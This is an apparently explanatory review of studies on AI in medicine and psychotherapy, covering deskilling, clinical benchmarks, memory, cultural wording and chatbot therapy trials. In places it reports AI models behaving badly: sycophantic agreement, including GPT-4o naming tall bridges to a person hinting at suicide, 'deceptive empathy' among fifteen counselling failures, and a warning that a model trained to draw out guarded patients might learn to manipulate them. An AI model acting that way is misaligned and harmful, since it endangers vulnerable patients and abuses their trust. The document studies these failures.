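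*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed thirteen Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% once it was removed. After adjustment, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

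The Norwegian data are compatible with a modest loss among the experienced doctors, of up to about 24% in the odds of finding such a polyp. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. Six of the thirteen Norwegian doctors did worse at the end than at the start, and five did better. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were working without AI on some patients while using it on others, so any deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone, though that would not help a hospital that intends to keep its AI.

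### Whether relational skills could fade too

There seems to be no comparable study of relational skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after exposure to AI and found only the Polish study. Two other sources offer reasons to investigate, but not measurements. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy lists deskilling among the risks of AI in therapy and argues that habitual reliance erodes practitioners' sense of responsibility for their own judgements. Some of the Australian clinicians Johnson and colleagues interviewed also worried about over-reliance and the loss of human judgement.

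A colonoscopy experiment cited by Pedersen and colleagues suggests how such a loss might happen. Doctors' eyes travelled less over the screen when AI was marking polyps, so they may have been searching less. Similarly, a therapist whose software flags signs of rupture might stop looking for signs it can't detect. If Marta's therapist grew used to a weekly summary of her sessions, she might not dwell on her sense of being managed when the summary showed nothing wrong.

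Measuring the change would be harder than counting polyps, but possible. Researchers could show therapists recorded sessions in which something went wrong, as the patient later confirmed, and ask them to mark when they noticed it. Half the therapists, chosen at random, would then use AI summaries for a year before all of them repeated the test with new recordings. Because the recorded patients would be strangers, the test would miss any decline in how well therapists remember and use their own history with a patient.

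### Lay people who ask a model for medical advice

Patients decide what to tell a model without a clinician's training in which facts matter. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne et al., 2025) tested how much this affects the advice they get. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, any source they would normally use.

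When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, they identified on average a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the people using the models at choosing the right action and significantly better at identifying a relevant condition, with odds about 1.76 times as high.

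Participants often didn't give the model details it needed, even though the scenario in front of them contained every detail. The models frequently mentioned a relevant condition that the participant then left out of the final answer, so over-reliance alone doesn't explain the low scores.

Real patients have to notice their symptoms, remember when they began and guess which ones matter, whereas these participants were given the symptoms in writing. That makes the patients' task harder, although they can check themselves for a rash or a stiff neck when asked, which helps. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at eliciting symptoms. A model that scores well on complete cases may still serve patients poorly if it doesn't prompt them for details they leave out.

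### Chatbots alongside therapy

Patients who already have a therapist can also take their problems to a chatbot. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites a 2026 study by McBain and colleagues in which one in five adolescents used AI for mental health reasons, many of them monthly or more often. That figure doesn't show how many of these users had a therapist, or how many gave the answers too much weight.

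There is little direct evidence on people who use both a chatbot and a therapist. Daniel Katz's accounts of the husband with his printout and the client who kept asking for reassurance are detailed, but they come from one practice. To find out whether such reliance is common or harmful, researchers would have to follow patients in therapy, record what they ask chatbots and what they tell their therapists, and see who improves. Even then, patients who are doing badly may turn to chatbots more, which would make the chatbots look harmful even if they were not.

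Marta's situation shows how a chatbot might mislead a patient who has typed nothing untrue. Suppose she asks one whether to stop therapy. She writes that she has been going for fourteen months, that her depression score has fallen and that she and her therapist now agree about everything. She doesn't mention the three-week absence or the fifth month, because she sees no connection between them and her question. Her therapist doesn't know she is thinking of leaving. If the chatbot tells her that she sounds ready to finish, she may cancel her next appointment by text message, and the therapist will lose the chance to ask why. The chatbot might instead suggest that she raise the question at her next session.

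## Tests of AI systems on history, nonverbal signs and culture

A chatbot could ask Marta whether anything unusual has happened in her therapy lately before telling her that she sounds ready to finish. It could also look up the cancelled session if it had access to her file, or hear her tone of voice if it had a microphone. Researchers have tested AI systems on versions of all these tasks, mostly with simulated patients. The systems do fairly well at finding a recorded fact but worse at working out which fact they lack, and they sometimes misread context already in their input.

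### Fetching and combining records

In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test called PhysAssistBench from the records of real American hospital patients, many of them in intensive care. The model plays a doctor's assistant and receives four requests in a row. It can search the record, question the patient or write a new entry. The researchers prepared the patient's answers in advance from the same record.

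The researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and also GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download. GPT-5.4 mini marked each reply against a checklist, and its marks agreed with those of trained human annotators on 95% of the items compared. In English, the models met an average of 83% of the checklist for looking up a single fact, 76% for updating the record, 55% for clinical reasoning and 48% for gathering information from two or more sources.

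Few models kept up their performance over a whole session. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, but each of its four replies met at least 60% of the checklist in only 23.5% of English sessions. With a threshold of 75%, that share fell to 8%.

The amount of evidence in the record had little effect on scores. The doctor's wording mattered more, because the model has to work out which earlier findings a phrase such as "given all this" refers to. Scores on such requests were 5.3 points lower than when the researchers spelled everything out. Marta's therapist was just as vague when she asked how treatment was going.

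All 14 models also did worse when they had to question the patient, by an average of 26.4 points. Du and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of drawing out subjective information in conversation. Part of the drop may also be because questioning the patient was mostly required in gathering and reasoning tasks, which were hard for the models anyway. Because the patient's answers were fixed, the test could measure whether a model asked and used the reply, but not whether it could persuade a reluctant patient to talk.

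### Memory across many sessions

Each PhysAssistBench session covers a single hospital stay, whereas Marta's therapist has to remember fourteen months. Developers of counselling software have begun to test memory over several sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

*DMT-CBT* (2026) tested AI systems on 20 simulated clients with six sessions each. A system with no memory of earlier sessions gave poor replies. A system that updated its notes during each session gave the best replies. One that used notes GPT-4.1 mini extracted from the whole transcript afterwards did less well.

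The kind of notes also matters. In *MACBT* (2026), a general summary of earlier sessions raised the continuity score from 0.87 to 1.48 on a scale from 0 to 3. A structured record of the client's distorted thoughts did much better, apparently because the general summary lost the details a therapist would use to decide the next step.

Adding a ready-made memory system may not help. *PsychAgent* (2026) reports that when existing ones were added to DeepSeek-V3.2, the model's counselling scores improved little and in some cases fell slightly. The paper suggests that a counsellor has to do more than recall facts, and must follow how a client's state of mind is changing and why an earlier intervention seemed a good idea. Each of these three teams was testing its own system, and *PsychAgent* cautions that its results are trends on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) rather than clinical evidence.

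Stored memories can also do harm. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests whether models stop using outdated facts, and *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether memories affect answers on unrelated topics or make a model more inclined to agree with the user. Suppose Marta's therapist once typed that Marta was avoiding her. A model that stored this note might still agree with the therapist six months later, when Marta is no longer avoiding her.

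### Asking before answering

A model given a patient record with little information could ask for more, but most models answer straight away. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) analysed 5,000 real queries to a commercial AI assistant, which were general rather than clinical, and found that over half lacked critical information. The models it tested asked for clarification in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models were not clearly better. One reason is that developers mostly train models on single exchanges and reward direct answers.

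*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested models on clinical cases without letting them ask questions. Their accuracy was between 58% and 69% with limited information and between 86% and 91% with full information, so asking the right questions could raise accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) describes a 2024 test called MediQ, in which models became worse at diagnosis when instructed to ask follow-up questions. Perhaps they asked about things that didn't matter and were then distracted by the answers.

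More recent models request plenty of information when a test prompts them to. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) counted the requests that 32 models made over three rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 made an average of 9.4 requests in the first round and 2.4 in the third. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode went from 7.9 to 2.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 6.7 to 1.4. The number fell from each round to the next for every model. The decline is hard to interpret, because a model may stop asking once it has the information it needs, or it may stop too soon.

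Checking whether a model asks particular questions is more informative. *KlinikeBench* (2026) does this with 333 cases written by clinicians, each listing questions the model must ask.

### Training a model to interview psychiatric patients

Models can also learn to ask better questions through practice. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, to conduct first interviews with psychiatric patients.

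A larger Google model first wrote 48,243 fictitious patients, and a third model played them in conversation. The simulated patient's mood and honesty changed from turn to turn, depending on how the interviewer behaved. The patient revealed important facts only after the interviewer had built some rapport and asked about them. Each script also included a rupture and specified what would trigger it. The larger model scored every interview, and training made the interviewer more likely to repeat high-scoring behaviour.

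In a test with people, 32 psychiatrists played patients in 120 typed conversations, half with the trained model and half with the original, which had the same instructions and tools. Another 15 psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model produced them, and gave the trained model the higher score in 77% of the matched pairs. The last two rows of the table come from separate tests with simulated patients.

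| Measure | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical skills (1 to 5, where 3 is satisfactory) | 2.32 | 3.04 |
| Appropriate list of possible diagnoses | 33% | 68% |
| Comprehensive and appropriate treatment plan | 27% | 47% |
| Typical number of turns the model took | 8 | 60 |
| Interviews missing at least one critical question | 97% | 61% |
| Failures to send a patient in acute danger to urgent care | 31% | 13% |

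The standard for missed questions was strict, since one omitted topic was enough to fail. The failures over urgent care are more worrying, although they come from 256 cases that the researchers designed to make the model fail. The trained model did worst when a patient hid a crisis behind ordinary physical complaints, for example by mentioning access to something lethal in the middle of a routine medical story. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that a filter that checks a model's replies for dangerous advice can't catch this kind of failure, because a question the model never asks leaves nothing in the reply to detect.

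The evidence on the relationship with the patient is mixed. The psychiatrists playing patients were more likely to report that the trained model built rapport (76% against 56%), but the independent raters saw no clear improvement in how well it fostered the relationship. A questionnaire on therapeutic alliance also showed no difference, but the psychiatrists marked it as not applicable in 50 of the 120 conversations because it was designed for longer treatment. A rupture scripted into a first interview is easier to simulate than Marta's, which depends on what happened nine months earlier.

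These results can't show how the trained model compares with a psychiatrist, because no psychiatrist conducted the interviews. The psychiatrists who played patients may have described symptoms in an unusually orderly way. Because the conversations were typed, the model couldn't tell the emotional flatness of schizophrenia from the slowed movements of severe depression, or notice that someone was drunk.

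The study also gives reason for caution about other tests with simulated patients. With simulated patients and an AI scorer, the benefit of training appeared about three times as large as it did when psychiatrists played the patients and scored the transcripts. The simulation was also very poor at predicting which cases would benefit. Schmidgall and colleagues add that a model rewarded for getting guarded patients to talk might learn to manipulate them.

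### Voice and movement

Some AI models accept speech directly, but they don't necessarily use its tone and pauses. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) examined four such models by training simple programs to detect intonation and emotion in the models' internal calculations. In three of them (a Qwen model, Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5), this information reached the part of the system that writes the answer, but the models underused it. A recording of the catch in Marta's voice could therefore reach a model and have little effect on what it writes.

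Other researchers have built narrower systems that look for signs of illness in patients' speech. *Validating objective and scalable speech markers of depression* (Menne, Dörr and colleagues, 2026) tested such markers in two separate groups of psychiatric patients. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) evaluated, in a large American health system, a model that uses both the words and the sound of speech. *Speech-based identification of suicide risk in patients with MDD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied whether speech could help identify suicide risk among people with major depression at a Beijing hospital.

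A voice marker's apparent success can depend on how researchers measure depression. Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026) found this in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, when they tested whether markers from one setting carried over to another. A marker that works with one questionnaire but not another may be picking up something that only the first emphasises, such as tiredness. Three of these four studies list companies among the researchers' affiliations, which makes independent replication more valuable.

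Estimating how depressed someone sounds is easier to test than working out what a particular silence means. *CBT-Audio* (2026) comes closer to a therapist's task by having models estimate a patient's distress from recordings of therapy sessions. But a patient who sounds calm or gets a low distress rating may still not be coping. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026), a survey of language models in mental health, warns that models often treat visible or audible cues as direct evidence of what a person feels, though that link may not hold in every context. It also reports that models can learn the quirks of a particular set of recordings instead of the emotions. A randomised trial like CONCERN's could show whether such estimates improve care.

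A model that speaks also produces nonverbal signs of its own. In *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations*, Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues (2026) gave scripted disclosures of mental health problems to OpenAI's gpt-realtime model and analysed 532 spoken and written responses. At the turn meant to draw the user out, the model's speech became shorter, faster, lower in pitch and quieter rather than warmer. Anyone reading only the transcript would miss this. The users were scripted, so the study can't show whether a patient would take the change as impatience.

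### Illness in the patient's own words

A model can be given every relevant fact and still go wrong because of how the patient describes the illness. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) took 1,000 questions in the style of American medical licensing exams and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite retell each case in three ways. The first version sounded like a doctor's summary. In the second, the patient talked about money and work, and in the third, about family and tradition, using bodily metaphors for the symptoms. A separate check confirmed that each retelling kept the original facts.

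Twelve models averaged 63.5% accuracy on the clinical version of the questions, 54.6% on the one about money and work, and 53.1% on the one about family and tradition. In one case, the clinical version said that a man with dementia had no hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease. In the cultural version, he said that he did not see phantoms or spirits that weren't there. Eight of 11 models then apparently took his denial as a symptom and chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations.

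Singh and colleagues tried several remedies with the 11 models that could carry them all out.

| Instructions to the model | Accuracy, clinical wording | Accuracy, patients' wording |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% |
| Ignore the patient's manner of speaking | 63.2% | 54.7% |
| Ignore it and reason step by step | 66.3% | 58.7% |
| Enter the facts in a fixed form, then answer from the form | 56.4% | 51.5% |
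| Rewrite the account as a clinical summary, then answer from the summary | 63.3% | 58.6% |

Rewriting roughly halved the gap between the two kinds of wording, although the models sometimes invented plausible details. It would also be risky in a clinic because the instructions told the model to leave out finances, work, family pressure and emotion. These rarely determine the answer to an exam question, but the most important clue in the case of Weiner's patient with asthma was a lost job, which this method would have removed.

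The wording may not fully explain the gap. The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and the model that wrote them was set to produce more varied text. Singh and colleagues found that neither the length nor the added details explained the gap, but they don't claim to have isolated the effect of the patient's voice. They treat the retellings as controlled templates rather than depictions of real communities. All 12 models tested were small ones that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral Small 24B. The larger models in this group showed no detectably smaller gap, but that result may not hold for the largest commercial models.

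### Language and cultural patterns

Some models also reason less well in French than in English. For *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026) wrote 180 cases in French, translated them into English and had two doctors score five models' answers out of 18. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 405B and BioMistral 7B, tested in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, tested in July 2025, scored slightly higher in English, by averages of 0.37 to 0.91 points. Only Llama's final diagnoses were significantly less accurate in French.

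OpenAI's o3, also tested in July 2025, showed no overall difference. Its typical score was a perfect 18 in both languages, so the test was too easy to reveal much about whether stronger models are closing the gap. Models also have far less Telugu or Somali text than French text to learn from, so the gap could be wider in those languages.

In PhysAssistBench, the models from American companies scored higher in Chinese than in English. Du and colleagues found that in English, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes skipped searches of the patient's record that it ran in Chinese. They suspect this is because English training text contains many statements that AI systems can't access medical records. So the language of a request can affect how much context a model collects, as well as how well it reasons about that context.

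People with depression report more bodily symptoms in some cultures and more low mood in others. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) tested whether widely used models reproduce this pattern, which clinical research has established. The models did poorly when prompted in English and somewhat better in local languages, but they tended to rank the symptoms in a similar order regardless of culture.

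A model that reproduced these patterns perfectly could still misjudge a patient who doesn't fit them, and the same problem arises with how doctors and patients behave in consultations. In *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations*, Shailya, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) compared consultations in India and the United States on measures such as who interrupts, how directive the doctor is and whether patients volunteer information. Patients participated more in the Indian consultations, but doctors kept firmer control. The American consultations were more balanced and open-ended.

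These measures are useful for checking a set of conversations, but they would become stereotypes if a developer turned them into rules for individual patients. For example, a model given the rule that Indian patients expect firm direction might stop asking them what they want, even if one of them had left her last doctor because he never asked.

Shailya and colleagues also found that when language models wrote Indian consultations, the conversations often drifted towards American patterns. The doctors explained and reassured too much, and the patients expressed gratitude in stock phrases. This is a problem for anyone who trains or tests a model on patients written by another model, as Singh's and Schmidgall's teams did, because a system could do well with such patients and still be unprepared for how people talk in a clinic in Hyderabad.

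### Fifteen ethical failures in AI counselling

Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, followed seven trained peer counsellors for 18 months as they tried to get language models to deliver CBT. The counsellors wrote and revised instructions for the models, then tested the models on themselves in 110 sessions. The researchers also simulated 27 sessions by giving a model clients' messages from published counselling transcripts, and three licensed psychologists reviewed its replies. The researchers identified 15 kinds of ethical failure across the 137 sessions and sorted them into five groups: poor adaptation to context, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, unfair discrimination, and poor handling of safety and crises.

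Two of the failures concern context directly. The models stuck rigidly to a method, for instance by labelling different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking". They also dismissed clients' experience, sometimes because they had lost track of what a client said early in the session. One client wrote that they came from the Global South, had broken family rules and felt sad to see their mother hurt by it. The model replied that a person's worth doesn't depend on what others say or do. One of the psychologists commented that the reply had nothing to do with the client's culture, religion or values.

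Cultural and religious bias are two more of the 15. When a user described a similar conflict between self-care and family values, a model recommended independence and personal boundaries, although the user was worried about their role in the family. In another session, a user described shame about a minority faith's ritual, which set off an automatic warning about extremism. The warning may have come from the platform's moderation software rather than the model.

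In the case of the broken family rules, the client had supplied the deciding context, but the model still gave a standard reply, much as Collins and Thorne's idea of overshadowing would predict. Asking more questions would have helped only if the model had also made better use of the answers.

The study shows that these failures occur, but not how often, and it didn't review human counsellors in the same way. In the simulated sessions, the client's lines came from an existing transcript, so the client couldn't object to a bad reply and get a better one. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku, all several generations old. PhysAssistBench and the psychiatric interview study tested much newer models, but on different tasks, so their results can't show whether the 15 failures have become rarer.

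### What a model could do with the Cultural Formulation Interview

The American Psychiatric Association published the Cultural Formulation Interview in 2013 in DSM-5, its manual of mental disorders. The interview's 16 questions help clinicians find out what an illness means to a patient without guessing from the patient's background. The clinician asks patients how they would describe the problem to family or friends, and what they and those close to them think caused it. Further questions cover the parts of their background that matter to them, how they have coped, what has kept them from getting help and what help they want now. The interview ends by asking whether they worry that they and the clinician might misunderstand each other because of their different backgrounds.

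A model could easily ask a patient these questions before an appointment, in the patient's own language, and the answers could stay in its input from then on. For example, when a widow hears her husband's voice at night, a model that receives only the words "hears a voice" may suggest psychosis. If the interview has recorded that her family regards such voices as an ordinary part of mourning, the model has good reason to consider grief first. It could also remind a doctor of that answer a year later, when a colleague's letter mentions hallucinations.

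Interpreting the answers is harder. The widow may say that the voice is normal because everyone in her family would agree, or because she is afraid of being called mad. An experienced interviewer would probably ask what the voice says and whether it ever frightens her, and might also want to speak to her daughter. A model could learn to ask these follow-up questions, since practice improved questioning in the psychiatric interview study. The simulated patients in that study had cultural backgrounds modelled on the Cultural Formulation Interview. But a language model wrote those backgrounds, and they may share the faults that Shailya and colleagues found in conversations written by models.

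The interview also depends on what patients notice about themselves. If software asked Marta whether her background might lead to misunderstandings, she might not mention that her family never reproaches the bereaved, because to her that is just good manners. She would be more likely to think of it if asked what she would say to a friend who had let her down and had just come back from a funeral. To ask that, the interviewer has to know about the funeral and suspect that Marta is angry.

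Researchers could test how much the interview helps by giving a model the same cases with and without the patients' answers. Clinicians who know the patients' communities could then judge the case formulations without knowing which ones were based on the answers. The patients could judge them too, and may be the only people who can tell whether a formulation reflects them as individuals or only describes their culture.

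## Whether treatment works without a human relationship

A model that received every fact about Marta, including the funeral and what happened in the fifth month, might advise her therapist well and still be a poor replacement for the therapist. Many therapists believe that the relationship itself helps patients recover. If they are right, no amount of information could replace it. Trials can test part of this belief by checking whether patients improve when software does the therapist's work.

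### Therapeutic alliance and recovery

The main evidence for the belief that treatment needs a human relationship is that patients who report a stronger therapeutic alliance tend to do better. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 studies of more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of about 0.28 between alliance and outcome. Alliance therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59% of patients with an above-average alliance have an above-average outcome, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

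The correlation doesn't prove that the alliance causes recovery. A patient whose depression lifts in the third week may warm to her therapist because she feels better. Or people who trust others easily may both get on well with their therapists and recover faster, whoever treats them.

Studies that follow patients from one session to the next give stronger evidence on whether a better alliance reduces symptoms. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) cites several in which a rise in a patient's alliance score predicted fewer symptoms at the next session, even after allowing for the effect of symptoms on alliance. These studies compare each patient with herself, so a trusting temperament can't explain the result. A change in her life, such as a new job, could still explain it if it improved both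 her mood and her view of therapy.

Even if a strong alliance does help, it may not have to be with a human. Beatty, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)*, gave a standard alliance questionnaire to 1,205 people within five days of their installing the Wysa chatbot. The average score was 3.64 out of 5, and the part about the bond averaged 3.98. Some of the researchers worked for Wysa's maker. Either people can form an alliance with software in less than a week, or the questionnaire measures something shallower than what therapists mean by the word, since Marta might also give her therapist top marks during the weeks when she agrees with everything.

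### The Therabot trial

In March 2025 Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot built on a language model and trained further on therapy dialogues prepared by experts. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes the study as the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that the 210 adults in the trial had symptoms of major depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers assigned 106 of them to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

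| Outcome | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in depression score, Therabot | 6.13 | 7.93 |
| Fall in depression score, waiting list | 2.63 | 4.22 |
| Advantage in anxiety (standard deviations) | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Advantage in weight concerns (standard deviations) | 0.82 | 0.63 |

These benefits are substantial, though smaller than some headline figures imply. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports an average 51% reduction in depressive symptoms, but this compares users only with their own starting scores. People on the waiting list improved by about half as much without Therabot.

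Users rated their alliance with Therabot at about 3.6 out of 5, according to the review *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Heinz and colleagues consider this comparable to outpatients' ratings of their alliance with human therapists. Wysa's users gave almost the same score after a few days.

Staff in the trial checked Therabot's replies after it sent them and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. The trial compared Therabot with a waiting list, so it can't show whether a human therapist would have done better.

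### Trials that compare AI with people

Hlynsson and colleagues made a more direct comparison, with 263 Swedish adults with social anxiety in six groups. Five groups took a nine-week online CBT course based on a self-help book, and the sixth was put on a waiting list. Four of the five also received weekly written feedback on their homework, from either an AI system or a human therapist. After the first few weeks, the AI feedback came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

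Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that average scores on a social anxiety scale from 0 to 68 fell from about 40 to about 28 with AI feedback and to about 26 with human feedback. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and they reported similar alliances and rates of unwanted effects.

The trial was too small to settle whether the AI feedback was as good as the therapists', because it stopped early, short of the 480 people the researchers had planned to recruit. They had decided in advance to call the AI feedback "non-inferior" only if they could rule out a disadvantage of more than 3.32 points. The 95% confidence interval, apparently in points on the same scale, ran from 3.62 in the AI's favour to 5.91 in the therapists' favour, so they could not rule that out.

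The trial also tested only a limited relationship. Each participant got about one message a week, and 10 of the 13 therapists were students in their final semester of training. A licensed psychologist read every AI message before it was sent but never changed one. The model received only the homework answers, without the participant's age or gender. If it did nearly as well as the therapists with that information alone, then commenting on homework from a structured course probably depends little on the missing context, but pacing Marta's therapy is a different task.

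A larger trial compared a chatbot called Kai with group therapy. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes*, assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. On a scale from 0 to 21, average anxiety fell by 0.9 points with Kai and rose by about 1.2 in both other groups. But group therapy was a weak comparison, since it did no better than the waiting list. According to Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants*, the groups met weekly for 90 minutes with about twenty students and one psychologist, so nobody can have had much individual attention. Students assigned to Kai could use it whenever they liked.

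*Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* (2026), which appears to report the same trial, found that students who felt a stronger alliance with Kai also improved more. The correlation that therapists cite in support of the human relationship therefore also occurs with software, so it can't by itself show that a human is necessary.

### Telling people who wrote the reply

People may value a reply more if they think a person wrote it. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a study in which lay people who didn't know the source rated ChatGPT's answers to everyday mental health problems at least as authentic, professional and practical as human answers. In another study they cite, revealing the source raised the ratings of human answers and left those of AI answers largely unchanged. The participants were rating answers, though, not using them to recover.

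Expectations can affect recovery. In a study of social anxiety that Hlynsson and colleagues also cite, some patients took the antidepressant escitalopram believing it was an active placebo, a pill that has side effects but doesn't treat the condition. Their response rate was less than a third of the rate among patients who knew they were taking escitalopram.

The Swedish trial tested whether something similar happens with therapy. Half of the people who received feedback were misinformed about who was writing it. Before the trial, about three in four expected a human to help them more, but what the researchers told them made no detectable difference to their symptoms or to the therapeutic alliance they reported. Some who received AI feedback wrote back that no one had ever understood them so well, and that the therapist had chosen the right profession.

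The deception may not have worked well enough for this result to be strong evidence that a person's presence doesn't matter. When the researchers asked participants afterwards who had written the feedback, most leaned towards AI, including many whose therapist was human. Only those who had a human therapist and had been told so leaned towards a human, and even they were unsure. All participants had also agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them. Few of them, then, can have been confident that a person was reading their homework, so the trial can't show how much such confidence helps patients like Marta, who has no doubt that her therapist exists.

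Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms in Young Adults*, held the label constant instead, telling all the participants who received therapy that their therapist was an AI. Thirty young adults typed to a chatbot running GPT-3.5, and another 30 typed to trained undergraduates. In the main analysis, neither group's anxiety improved significantly more than that of 30 people who received no therapy. But those who had unknowingly talked to a person reported more benefit than the chatbot group, and participants' comments described the human help as more flexible and emotionally supportive. Since both groups believed they were talking to software, the difference probably came from what the students wrote. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a better model might write similar replies.

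### When a kind reply is the wrong one

The Therabot trial screened out people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, tested how models respond to such patients. They wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms, and used one question to judge whether a reply was appropriate. In one message, a person who has just lost a job asks about tall bridges in New York. GPT-4o expressed sympathy, recommended a mental health professional and then named some bridges.

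GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time, and the older Llama 2 did much worse. Sixteen human therapists did so 93% of the time. The models had the most trouble with delusions, where GPT-4o's replies were appropriate about 45% of the time. When a person claimed to be dead, every model asked to hear more and none told the person they were alive. Some therapists might also ask before contradicting, so the marking was strict, but the human score suggests that most therapists could meet the standard. Five commercial chatbots, including Pi and Noni, from the counselling site 7 Cups, replied appropriately to only about half the messages.

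In these cases the model had the information it needed but misused it. Moore and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, which works against any treatment that requires a therapist to challenge a patient.

The same study tested the models for stigma. The researchers gave them short descriptions of people with depression, alcohol dependence, schizophrenia or ordinary troubles, and asked questions such as whether the model would work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75%, but neither did so for the people with ordinary troubles. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not predict how a model treats a patient.

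Chatbots can also fail in less obvious ways. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025), Scholich, Barr and colleagues had 17 licensed therapists reply to two scripted conversations, one about a relationship and the parents involved, the other about depression leading to suicidal thoughts. The researchers compared these replies with those of chatbots and showed the therapists conversations with three of the chatbots: ChatGPT running GPT-4, Pi and Replika, in their May 2024 versions.

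| Average across the two conversations | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |
| Requests to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Affirmation | 0.8 | 2.3 |

A therapist gets missing context by asking questions, so a chatbot that gives advice early and asks little will lack any information the patient didn't volunteer. This drawback didn't show up in the script, because the next message was the same no matter what anyone had asked.

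Later tests give a better picture of routine sessions. Limbic's press release *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* describes a study of 227 people in which clinicians rated transcripts without knowing who had conducted the sessions. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, combined with Limbic's software, scored higher than licensed therapists. The ratings measured session quality, not whether anyone recovered.

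Chatbots still seem weak at adapting to the individual. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which chatbots displayed remarkable empathy but didn't consistently fit CBT techniques to the user. In *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?* (Erdem, Kafescioğlu and Başer, 2026), 12 experienced couple and family therapy supervisors rated one transcript without being told that the therapist was a customised version of ChatGPT. They found it moderately competent, but weak on pacing, connecting with the client and culture. They took it for a beginner with less than 500 hours of experience.

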